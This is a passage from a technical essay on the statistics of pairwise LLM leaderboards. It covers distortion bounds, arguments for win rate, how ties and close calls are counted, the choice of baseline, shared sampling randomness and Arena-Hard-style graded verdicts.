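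The proposed method, the sign estimator, relies on this result. It looks for utilities whose order agrees with as many individual votes as possible, ignoring how far apart they are. In a test on simulated personas, without assuming symmetry, it disagreed with the population's average preferences in 8% of cases, compared with 12% for the usual fit. It recovers which option is better on average and, in linear models, the relative importance of different features, but not the overall size of the preferences.

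If every user voted many times on the same pair, with independent errors, an evaluator could estimate each person's margin separately and then average the results. But an arena visitor usually votes once on a pair, and someone asked again would probably remember their first vote. Without repeated votes, the evaluator has to infer hidden groups of users from pooled data, using mixture models that Fang and colleagues call "notoriously difficult to analyze".

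Response times offer another clue, because people usually decide faster when one option seems much better. It is a known problem in choice theory that choices reveal nothing about preferences without some assumption about the noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if a majority votes for A, and A is level or ahead among the votes cast within every time limit, however short, then A has the higher average utility, whatever the shape of the noise.

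In the 60/40 example without errors, B's supporters feel more strongly, so they would vote first and B would lead among the early votes. That lead would correctly prevent the evaluator from concluding from A's 60% that A is better on average. The method requires response times to depend mainly on how different the options seem. That is less plausible for arena votes, where the time probably depends a lot on how long the answers are and how fast the visitor reads.

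### Distortion, or what the missing margins can cost

Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into a group decision, and it has a measure for this kind of loss. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced the idea of distortion. A voting rule chooses a winner from people's rankings alone. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio between the welfare that the best option would have provided and the welfare that the chosen option provides:

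$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{all utilities}} \; \frac{\text{total utility of the best option}}{\text{total utility of the chosen option}}$$

A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option, while a rule with a distortion of 3 can choose an option with a third of the welfare that the best option would give.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), gives a simple example. Half of the voters prefer A, half prefer B, and the voting rule happens to pick A. A's supporters may be almost indifferent, valuing each option at about 1/2, while B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0. With 100 voters, A's total utility is then about 25 and B's is about 75, so the chosen option has a third of the utility of the other.

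If each voter's two utilities add up to 1, as in that case, a larger majority limits how much worse the winner can be than its rival. The rival's total utility can be at most 2.33 times the winner's when the winner has 60% of the votes, and at most 1.22 times when it has 90%. If the utilities don't have to add up to a fixed total, there is no limit, because a few voters could have an enormously strong preference for the rival.

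The ratio also depends on where the utility scale places zero. In the original 60/40 example, B's average score of 6.8 is 1.17 times A's 5.8. Adding 10 to every score leaves the margins unchanged but lowers the ratio to 1.06. Distortion is therefore most informative when a score of zero has a real meaning, such as that the answer has no value to the user.

### How large the loss can be for AI models

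Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate distortion for noisy voters. They mainly study training on human preferences, but they also apply the results to leaderboards. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and votes according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. All users share a parameter $\beta$, the inverse of the noise scale. They also assume unlimited votes, so there is no sampling error, but in the basic case each user contributes only one comparison.

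Under these assumptions, no method of combining the votes can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. A Bradley-Terry ranking has a distortion above this value and at most its square.

| $\beta$ | How often a user with the largest possible gap picks the better option | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for a Bradley-Terry ranking |
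|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows as voters become more reliable, for the same reason that less noise made the 60/40 estimate worse. When voters never make errors, their votes reveal only the order of their preferences.

The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which every pair of options is tied. For example, with $\beta = 5$, 20% of users might value model A at 1 and all other models at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. A then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with any rival, and the rivals tie with each other, but A's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each rival. An evaluator who saw only tied results among many models could do no better than guess which one is A.

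For large $\beta$, the distortion of a Bradley-Terry ranking is at least about $\beta$, twice the unavoidable amount. On Chatbot Arena, the top-ranked model could therefore give users only about $1/\beta$ as much utility on average as another model on the list. Gölz and colleagues also show that the loss can be unlimited if some pairs appear far more often than others. This concerns them because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often. Chatbot Arena reweights votes by how often each pair appears, which should reduce this risk.

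Another method, Maximal Lotteries, has the lowest possible distortion. It chooses a random mixture of options that no single option beats on average. That can work for training a model, which may answer differently at different times, but it doesn't give a leaderboard an ordinary ranking.

These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. It simulated one comparison per person and calculated welfare from held-out ratings. A training method based on Maximal Lotteries had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group did worst. The paper's own method, which can serve different coffees to different groups, reduced this to 1.08. This is encouraging, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than comparing hundreds of models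 on every kind of question.

Losses can occur even if all users agree. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats questions as the voters and strategies for answering them as the candidates. In an example like the paper's, strategy A scores 10, 10 and 0 on three questions, B scores 0, 0 and 10, and C scores 9, 9 and 5. C comes second on every question and has the highest total, 23 to A's 20, but counting wins favours A because it beats C on two of the three questions.

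Zhao and colleagues prove that a loss of this kind can remain even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. In their model of training, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of available strategies. The result applies to an AI model that can't always identify in advance which strategy suits a question.

### The formal case for win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) make the strongest formal argument for evaluating models by win rate. They start from pairwise data, which consist of prompts, answers from a model and an opponent, and verdicts on which answer is better. They then prove that only one kind of evaluation respects both the preferences in the data and how common each prompt and answer is.

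The first of the theorem's two conditions, preference-consistency, applies when there is one prompt and each side gives one fixed answer. In that case, a model's score must depend only on the probability that the judge prefers its answer, and must rise with that probability. Without this condition, a model could score well by giving answers that judges dislike.

The second condition, prevalence-consistency, requires the overall score to be an average weighted by how often each kind of prompt or answer occurs. If 30% of the prompts are about cooking, the score on cooking prompts must count for 30% of the overall score. Answers from the model and its opponent must likewise be weighted by how often each gives them. Without this condition, an evaluation could reward a model for correctly ranking answers that it almost never produces.

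Together, the conditions leave only one form of score. If $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer, the score must be

$$\text{score} = \text{average over prompts and answers of } h(p)$$

where $h$ is any strictly increasing function. The proof is short. The first condition fixes the score for a single pair of answers as $h(p)$, and the second requires the evaluator to combine those scores by plain averaging. If $h(p) = p$, the result is the ordinary win rate.

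A serious argument for counting wins is that a plain win rate doesn't require the evaluator to assume anything about the shape of the noise or to decide how one user's 4 points compare with another user's 1 point. Each vote counts the same, as in an election, and anyone with the votes can check the result. A Bradley-Terry strength, by comparison, already requires assuming that each model has the same strength against every opponent.

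### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers more than the ordinary win rate, because the score also depends on the function $h$. Zhang and Ranganath explain that if $h$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds for individual answers, the score is the difference in average reward, which is their term for utility. In the original 60/40 example, with the rows as prompts again, the choice of $h$ can change which model wins. At a noise scale of 1, A's ordinary win rate is 44.6% and its average log-odds are $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 4 = -1.0$, exactly the average margin, so both scores favour B. At a noise scale of 0.5, A's win rate is 52.9%, which favours A, but its average log-odds are −2.0, which still favours B. Both scores satisfy the theorem, so it can't determine which model is better.

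The choice of $h$ doesn't always matter. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, every version of the score has the same ideal winner, an AI model that gives the best possible answer to every prompt. But evaluators usually compare models that each win on some prompts, and then $h$ determines how much a near-certain win counts compared with a narrow one.

In practice, the average of $p$ is easier to estimate than the average log-odds. A single verdict is a win or a loss, so the evaluator can estimate the average of $p$ by averaging verdicts. This doesn't work for log-odds, because the log-odds of a single verdict are infinite. Assigning other numbers to wins and losses doesn't help, because their average is linear in $p$ and log-odds are not. To calculate average log-odds, the evaluator needs a probability for each prompt, which requires many votes on the same pair or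 some other source of information.

Even those probabilities wouldn't recover the margins of users who disagree. When the rows of the example are users, there is only one prompt and one pair of answers, so $p$ is the pooled 44.6% and the log-odds are −0.22, not −1.0. Under the first condition, two populations with the same pooled probability must receive the same score, even if one is nearly indifferent and the other contains a minority with a great deal at stake. The condition therefore excludes users' margins from the start, and the proof only works out the consequences.

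The theorem therefore shows that margins can't be determined from pairwise verdicts alone, though they may still matter. Zhang and Ranganath limit their conclusion to preference data when they call win rate "the only evaluation that can matter based on preference data alone". Other measures need further assumptions or other kinds of data.

Whitfill and Slocum reach a compatible result but draw the opposite lesson. They prove that no training method that uses only better-or-worse verdicts can always find the model its developer would most prefer, because the verdicts don't show how to weigh one prompt against another. In their illustration, model B wins on two of three prompts through small improvements worth 0.2 each, while model A wins on the third by fixing a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100. They propose also measuring the margin by asking people how much they would pay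 for the better answer.

They also used more than 25,000 such payments to test the Bradley-Terry shortcut. On held-out data, a model trained on the payments predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained only on the verdicts. This suggests the verdicts lacked real information about strength of preference, although the first model had the advantage of training on the same kind of number it had to predict.

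Zhang and Ranganath's theorem lets the evaluator choose the mix of prompts, so an evaluator can give important prompts more weight and still satisfy its conditions. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, A's win rate would exceed 50% if the medical prompt counted more than twice as much as each of the others. To match the stated values, it would have to count 500 times as much. The verdicts are the same under either weighting, so the evaluator has to base the weight on other information.

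## How ties and close calls shape the totals

A plain win rate gives every comparison the same weight, even when the two answers are nearly equal. Judges then have little basis for choosing between them, yet such cases can make up most of the comparisons. These close calls can make a large lead look small, and can change which model wins if judges decide them by some minor preference.

### The arithmetic of close calls

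Suppose models A and B answer 100 prompts. On 80 of them, the answers are so similar that the judge's choice is a coin flip. On the other 20, one answer is clearly better, and A wins 18 of those. A will also win about 40 of the 80 close calls, so its overall win rate is about 58%, a lead of about 56 Elo points. If the evaluator removed the close calls, A's win rate would be 90%, a lead of 382 points, even though neither model's answers had changed.

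Let $q$ be the share of close calls, $c$ the share of close calls that A wins, and $d$ the share of decisive comparisons that A wins. Then

$$\text{win rate} = q\,c + (1-q)\,d$$

The example's 80% share of close calls is deliberately high. With 40%, A's win rate would be 74% and its lead 182 points, still less than half of 382.

Random choices in close calls pull a win rate towards 50% but never past it, whereas a preference for a certain style can reverse which model leads. Suppose 80% of comparisons are close calls, and judges choose A in 58% of them because they slightly prefer its formatting. B wins the other 20% of comparisons 70 to 30. A's win rate is $0.8 \times 58\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 52.4\%$, a lead of about 17 Elo points, even though B usually gave the better answer when there was a clear difference.

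If 80% of comparisons are close calls, A needs to win only 55% of them to cancel out B's advantage. If 40% are close calls, A needs to win 80% of them. A mild preference for one model's style can therefore reverse a result like this only when close calls are very common.

Letting judges declare a tie can remove the effect of style. The next table shows both examples, assuming that judges who can declare a tie would do so in every close call. A minus sign means B leads.

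| Treatment of close calls | A wins 90% of decisive comparisons | A wins 30% of decisive comparisons, but judges like its style |
|---|---|---|
| Judge must choose | 58.0% (+56 points) | 52.4% (+17) |
| Tie, counted as half a win | 58.0% (+56) | 46.0% (−28) |
| Tie, left out | 90.0% (+382) | 30.0% (−147) |

Real judges may not declare ties so freely. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 declared a tie on only 3.9% of pairs when it saw both answers together. If judges pick a winner whenever they notice any difference, the tie option won't keep style from affecting the total.

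Where judges do use it, a tie option also makes the result more certain, because each tie counts as exactly half a win instead of a random win or loss. In the first example, with 1,000 comparisons, the 95% interval around 58% extends about 3.1 percentage points either way if judges must choose and 1.3 points if they can declare ties. An evaluator without a tie option would need more than five times as many comparisons to reach the same precision.

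### Three ways to count a tie

The Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for ties, so evaluators who use it usually convert them into wins and losses. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, describe how Chatbot Arena does this. Each win or loss counts as two matches with the same result, and each tie counts as one win and one loss, so a tie is worth half a win to each side. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls this a common heuristic and argues that a statistical model that gives ties their own probability is more natural.

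Statisticians have had such models for over fifty years. Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, adds a threshold $\eta$ to the Bradley-Terry model. The judge perceives the difference between the two competitors with some error, as in the random-utility account, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than the threshold. With the strengths $u_i$ from before,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j - \eta)}}$$

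The chance that $j$ wins has the same form with $i$ and $j$ swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. A threshold of zero gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Davidson's model, from 1970, treats a tie as a third option that competes with the other two. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two competitors' positive numbers:

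$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j + \nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j + \nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}$$

The parameter $\nu$ controls how common ties are. In both models, ties become more likely as the two competitors get closer in strength.

These methods can produce very different leads from the same votes. When every close call in the first example is a tie, A wins 18 comparisons, B wins 2 and 80 are ties.

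| Method | A's lead in Elo points | A's implied win rate if judges had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Ties as half-wins | 56 | 58% |
| Rao-Kupper | 206 | 77% |
| Davidson | 382 | 90% |

The leads differ because each method assumes something different about how judges who declared a tie would have voted if they had to pick a side. Counting each tie as half a win assumes they would have picked at random. Rao and Kupper's model assumes they would still lean slightly towards the better answer, so A would win more than half of the former ties. Davidson's model assumes the ratio of A's wins to B's would stay at 9 to 1. The 100 verdicts aren't enough to determine which assumption is right, since the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both reproduce them exactly. Asking the same judges to pick a side on the tied pairs would show which is right.

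*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested the older Rao-Kupper and Davidson models on 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons among 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were ties. Both models fit the ties poorly. The typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair of chatbots was 103.5 for Rao-Kupper and 109.8 for Davidson, averaged with more weight on pairs with many votes. Both use a single tie parameter for all 3,455 pairs, which is probably too simple. Some chatbots may be more prone to ties than others for reasons unrelated to strength, such as giving short, standard answers.

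Ameli and colleagues therefore gave each pair its own threshold. Estimating 3,455 separate thresholds would risk fitting noise, so they built each one by adding a contribution from each of the two models. An evaluator can choose how many numbers describe each contribution. With 20 numbers per model and extra terms for correlated performance, this "factored" version of Rao-Kupper reduced the typical error from 103.5 ties to 15.8.

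Much of that improvement disappeared on new data. The largest version has 3,225 parameters, nearly as many as there are pairs. When Ameli and colleagues fitted it to 90% of the votes and predicted the rest, its error on ties was 67.1, about the same as the original model's 67.4. A smaller version with 10 numbers per model and no extra terms had an error of only 32.1. Letting pairs differ in how often they tie seems to help, but much less than the best fit to past votes suggests.

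The treatment of ties barely affected the rankings. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 statistical models, including ones that ignored ties and ones that counted them as half-wins, and the lowest Kendall correlation between any two rankings was 0.96. At most about 2% of pairs of AI models changed order between two rankings, mostly among lower-ranked models. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate audio and video, reports the same order whether it uses Davidson, Rao-Kupper or half-wins. Evaluators who need only an order can use almost any of these methods, but those who publish leads in points should say which method they used.

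### What a draw means

When a rating system counts a draw as half a win for each side, it moves the two models' ratings closer together. This makes sense in chess, where a draw against a stronger player is evidence of skill, but less sense when two chatbots draw because the question was easy, such as what the capital of France is.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether draws between AI models are evidence of equal ability. They used three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on search tools and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. The team went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this once with updates after every vote and once with no updates after draws. Both times, they predicted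 the result of every vote, including the draws, and they predicted a draw when the two models' estimated chances of winning were close enough.

Ignoring the draws made the predictions slightly better. Averaged over the three sets, accuracy rose in relative terms by 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 (a newer version of Glicko) and 0.5% for TrueSkill, a system designed for matching video-game players. For example, Bradley-Terry's accuracy on the search data went from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so the improvement came from skipping draws, not from making fewer updates.

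To see when draws happen, the team then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. A draw was 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were less common only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps, and only by 4% to 11%.

This conflicts with the assumption in Rao-Kupper and Davidson that draws mainly come from evenly matched models. It may also help explain why a single tie parameter fit the Arena data so badly, and it suggests that adding easy prompts to a benchmark would shrink every lead on it even if the models stayed the same.

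Draws can still help show how much the choice of model matters. If two models give equally good answers to 80% of a firm's questions, the firm has little to gain on those questions from choosing the stronger one. Leaving out the draws would hide that. Tang and colleagues found evidence against using draws to estimate which model is stronger, though the gains from leaving them out were small. Publishing the shares of wins, draws and losses separately, such as 18%, 80% and 2%, lets readers judge both which model is stronger and how much the choice matters.

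Arena now combines votes collected under different rules for ties. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. When a user skips the vote in one of these battles, Arena doesn't count it, so every vote counted there favors one model. Its regular battles still allow ties.

If users skip the close calls, these new votes will show larger leads than regular battles between the same two models. In the first example, A gets 58% in regular battles with ties counted as half-wins, and 90% in converted chats where users skip every close call. If half the counted votes came from each source, A would get 74%. If users pick a side in close calls instead, small biases will have more influence, and Arena has already had to correct for two such biases in these votes. The converted chats also contain longer, harder prompts and more coding. That probably makes close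 calls less common, but it makes it hard to tell how much of any change in scores comes from the missing ties.

### How few votes can change the leader

When two models are nearly level, a few votes can decide which one ranks first. Huang and colleagues measured how few votes someone would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to check that the order had changed.

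In an older set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large influence on a Bradley-Terry fit because a vote affects a model's estimated strength roughly in proportion to how surprising it is. Losing a comparison it had a 95% chance of winning counts almost twice as much against a model as losing to an equal.

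| Votes or games | Number removed to change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two votes behind the 0.003% figure were a worst case, chosen from all 57,477 because removing them would change the result the most. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly change nothing. The percentage is also small partly because the total includes tens of thousands of votes between other models, which have little effect on the gap between these two. NBA results are nearly as fragile by this measure, though few people would consider them mostly noise.

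The test does show that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, so there was no real basis for calling either the best. A confidence interval would usually show such a tie, but some of the rankings that Huang and colleagues derived from these intervals were fragile too. In some cases, removing a small share of votes meant that a model was no longer alone in first place.

MT-bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because experts judged the answers and its 80 questions were designed to bring out differences between models. It also included only six models, so the top two were less likely to be close. For arenas, they recommend using prompts that separate models better and recording how confident each voter is. Adding confidence would need little new mathematics, because the regression already gives each vote a weight.

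### Comparisons lost to the choice of baseline

A benchmark that compares every model with one baseline, as AlpacaEval does, can also produce ties between models it never compares directly. If models A and B both lose to the baseline on a prompt, they tie on that prompt, even if A's answer was far better than B's.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of 750 prompts. They had five judges compare every pair among 22 models, which took more than 850,000 comparisons, and then checked how the models would have ranked with each one as the only baseline.

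The strongest model, o3, was the worst choice of baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 beat all 21 rivals on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so two-thirds of the prompts did not distinguish those rivals from one another. A prompt is informative about two models if they get different verdicts against the baseline, counting "slightly better" and "clearly better" as different. With o3 as the baseline, prompts were informative 45% of the time on average. The best baseline by this measure, o3 Mini, reached 61%.

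Models in the middle of the ranking make better baselines because they beat some rivals and lose to others, while nearly every model loses to a very strong baseline and beats a very weak one. With o3 as the baseline, the ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from all pairs, compared with 0.96 for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. Xu and colleagues had found that rankings depend on the baseline because judges are inconsistent. These results point to another cause, since even a consistent judge can't separate two models that both lose to the baseline every time.

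Uninformative prompts also increase the total number of prompts an evaluator needs. Suppose one model gets the better verdict on 55% of the informative prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5% false-positive rate, the evaluator needs 617 informative prompts. If 39% of prompts are uninformative, as with the best baseline, the evaluator needs 1,012 prompts in total. With o3 as the baseline, the total is 1,372. Both totals exceed the benchmark's 750 prompts. If the share were 60% instead, the totals would be 251 and 341, so the benchmark can detect larger differences.

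The totals above come from a sign test, which counts only which model got the better verdict. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also simulated a test that uses how far apart the verdicts were, which recovers some of the information the sign test leaves out. With 54% of prompts informative, the average for their baselines, this test needed 930 prompts to detect the smaller lead, compared with 1,143 for the sign test.

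The team advises choosing a mid-ranked baseline and reporting the share of informative prompts. Evaluators can estimate that share from a few prompts. With at least eight models, estimates from just 10 prompts correlated above 0.91 with the full results. An evaluator with only three models can do without an outside baseline, because comparing every pair takes no more judgments than comparing each model with one.

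### Luck in the answers themselves

Some wins and losses come from chance in how the answers are generated, before any judge compares them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one at random from a weighted list of options. Two identical copies can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, and one can beat the other.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the models being compared the same random numbers. Two identical copies would then always give identical answers. Models that differ slightly would give the same answer more often than they would with separate random numbers, so more of the remaining differences would come from the models themselves. This takes no extra computation, but the method as described requires models with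 the same token vocabulary, and the evaluator has to control the random numbers.

On benchmarks with known answers, shared randomness doesn't change the expected difference in accuracy, but it can make the estimate more precise. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, A answers correctly 60% of the time and B 50%. With separate random numbers, each model will often be right when the other is wrong, and the variance of the difference in their scores is 0.49. With shared random numbers, A is right whenever B is, and also in another 10% of cases. The expected difference is still 10 percentage points, but the variance falls to 0.09. In experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on three benchmarks, shared randomness let Corvelo Benz and colleagues reach the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples.

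In pairwise comparisons, using the same random numbers for both models can change the win rate, even with unlimited samples. Suppose a prompt has a one-word answer, and models A and B each give the same weak answer 40% of the time. The rest of the time, A gives an excellent answer and B gives a good one, so A wins outright 60% of the time. With separate random numbers, both give the weak answer 16% of the time, so A's win rate is 68%, counting ties as half-wins. With shared random numbers and the standard sampling method, both give the weak answer 25% of the time, and A's win rate is 72.5%. A's lead grows from 131 to 168 Elo points, although neither model has changed.

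The win rate changes because it depends on which answers are paired. An average score depends only on how often each model gives each answer, so it stays the same, which is an advantage when measuring how much better a model is.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, with more than two models, generating answers with shared random numbers can produce a different ranking than generating them with separate ones. They argue that a model's apparent advantage may therefore come from randomness instead of a real difference between the models. In their experiments, win rates also differed between the two methods on prompts from Chatbot Arena, with a strong language model as the judge. It's less clear that the win rate with shared randomness is the correct one, because people who use two chatbots get answers generated with separate random numbers, and the ordinary win rate describes what they would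 see.

### Evidence that rankings can survive close calls

A ranking based mostly on close calls may still be useful. The best evidence for this comes from Remeli and Hardt, who compared pairwise rankings with accuracy on five benchmarks. Their comparison also shows how judges choose between answers when correctness doesn't settle the choice.

The researchers ranked between 10 and 27 models on each benchmark. The questions covered mathematics, science, general facts and reasoning. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. A small language model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared pairs of answers without seeing the solution. It had to choose the answer it was more confident was correct and could not declare a tie.

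In about 58% of the answer pairs, both answers were correct or both were wrong. Remeli and Hardt call these pairs non-discriminative. A ranking based on them alone had an average Kendall correlation of 0.68 with the accuracy ranking, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. This means that 16% of model pairs were in the wrong order instead of 10%. If the judge had effectively flipped a coin on the non-discriminative pairs, the ranking would have been random, but the more accurate model tended to win even when its answer was no more correct.

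One reason was echo, the team's term for when a model continues past its final answer, repeating itself or inventing further questions. To test whether echo caused judges to reject an answer, the team added it to answers in 500 pairs that had none. The judge for this experiment, o3, originally chose answer A 65% of the time. Adding echo to A reduced this to 29%, and adding it to B raised it to 81%. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, echo had no clear effect, but that test had only 108 pairs and could have missed a small effect.

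Echo was also more common in models that got more questions wrong. On the reasoning benchmark, a detector found it in 65% of answers, but the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. So when judges rejected an answer with echo, they were usually rejecting the less accurate model's answer. Correcting for length, formatting and the judges' bias toward models from their own family changed the rankings very little.

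This weakens the argument that style can reverse a result. In the earlier example, B gave better answers but judges preferred A's style, so the close calls favoured the worse model. In Remeli and Hardt's data, the cues that judges used in close calls mostly favoured the better model, and close calls of that kind add evidence about which model is better.

Even pure coin flips don't have to disturb a ranking. If every pair of models has the same share of close calls, and each side wins half of them, the formula for the win rate becomes

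$$\text{win rate} - 50\% = (1-q)\,(d - 50\%)$$

Every lead shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the models stays the same. Coin flips can change the order only if some pairs of models have more of them than others, or if there are too few votes to average them out. But the size of the lead still depends on $q$, which depends on the prompts.

Weak judges can also produce useful rankings this way. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% correctly. When it marked single answers as right or wrong, it put 38.2% of model pairs in the wrong order. As Remeli and Hardt emphasized at ICML 2026, pairwise comparison reduced this to 20%, though that was still the judge's worst result on the five benchmarks. Across all five, the stronger judges gpt-oss-120b and o3 did slightly better than gpt-oss-20b, with average Kendall correlations of about 0.82, while phi-4 and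 Gemma 3 27B did worse, with 0.60 and 0.65.

How far these findings apply to a public arena is uncertain. Echo is an obvious defect that strong models may rarely show. Two leading models can differ in subtler ways, such as tone or length, that might be unrelated to accuracy. Remeli and Hardt also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which made the ranking easier. Restoring those models on one benchmark lowered the correlation only from 0.85 to 0.82, so their removal probably didn't matter much there.

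The study did not test models that developers had trained to win comparisons. Such training could teach a weaker model to write like a stronger one and so break the link between style and accuracy. The benchmarks also had one correct answer per question and counted every wrong answer equally, whether it was a harmless slip or a harmful response. The study therefore supports using pairwise comparison to rank models by how often they are right, even when most comparisons are between two right answers or two wrong ones. It can't show whether the same ranking reflects how bad their mistakes are.

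## Asking the judge how much better

The most direct way to learn the size of a win is to ask the judge. The judge picks a grade such as "slightly better" or "much better" rather than only naming a winner, and the evaluator converts the grades into numbers. This takes little extra work, because the judge has to read both answers anyway. But the evaluator has to decide how many slight wins equal one big win, and two judges may mean different things by "much better".

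### From a grade to a number

Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the benchmark grades answers. A language-model judge first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's and chooses one of five labels: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, the two are about the same, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. The judge grades each prompt twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, so 500 prompts produce 1,000 verdicts.

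Li and colleagues wanted a scale that "penalizes models more heavily for large losses". According to Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Arena-Hard credits a model with three wins for each "significantly better" verdict, one win for each "slightly better" and half a win for each tie. If $S$ is a model's number of strong wins, $s$ its number of slight wins and $t$ the number of ties, A's share is

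$$\text{share}_A = \frac{3S_A + s_A + 0.5\,t}{3(S_A + S_B) + s_A + s_B + t}$$

Every model faces the same baseline, so a plain Bradley-Terry fit to these weighted wins only puts each model's share on another scale.

*WildBench* (2024) is a benchmark of tasks from real users. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, works through a checklist for each task before it grades one answer against the other. WildBench converts the grades to equally spaced rewards between −1 and +1, then averages the rewards over 1,024 tasks and three baseline models.

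In a more recent benchmark, HypoArena, models receive incomplete evidence, such as fragments of logs from a failing server, and propose hypotheses worth investigating. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare the models' hypotheses in both orders, using the same five levels. They converted each verdict to a "win-share" between 0 and 1, averaged the win-shares from the two orders, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with Davidson's tie parameter.

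| Verdict on A's answer | *WildBench* reward | HypoArena win-share | Arena-Hard count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | +1 | 1 | 3 wins for A |
| Slightly better | +0.5 | 0.75 | 1 win for A |
| Tie | 0 | 0.5 | half a win each |
| Slightly worse | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 win for B |
| Much worse | −1 | 0 | 3 wins for B |

The first two columns of numbers show the same measure on different scales, so an average reward of +0.10 corresponds to a win-share of 55%. Arena-Hard counts a strong win as three slight wins instead of two, and a strong verdict also makes up more of the total.

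This second difference matters when one model always wins. If A's answer is slightly better on every prompt, its win-share is 75%, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would turn into a lead of 191 Elo points. If A's answer is much better on every prompt, its win-share is 100%. Arena-Hard's weights give A 100% in both cases.

Equal steps therefore partly solve the earlier problem that a judge who never makes a mistake gives a slightly better model an infinite lead. They also change what the rating means. A lead of 191 points normally means a model wins about 75% of its comparisons, but here A wins all of them.

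A win-share of 0.5, averaged over the two orders, could come from two ties or from a judge that preferred whichever answer came first. Zhong and colleagues therefore also record whether both verdicts favoured the same model.

Some evaluators collect grades but leave them out of the main score. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, uses Arena-Hard's five labels but calculates a plain win rate that counts ties as half-wins. It also reports how often the judge used each label, but only as a sign of how decisive the judge was.

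### How the weights can change the leader

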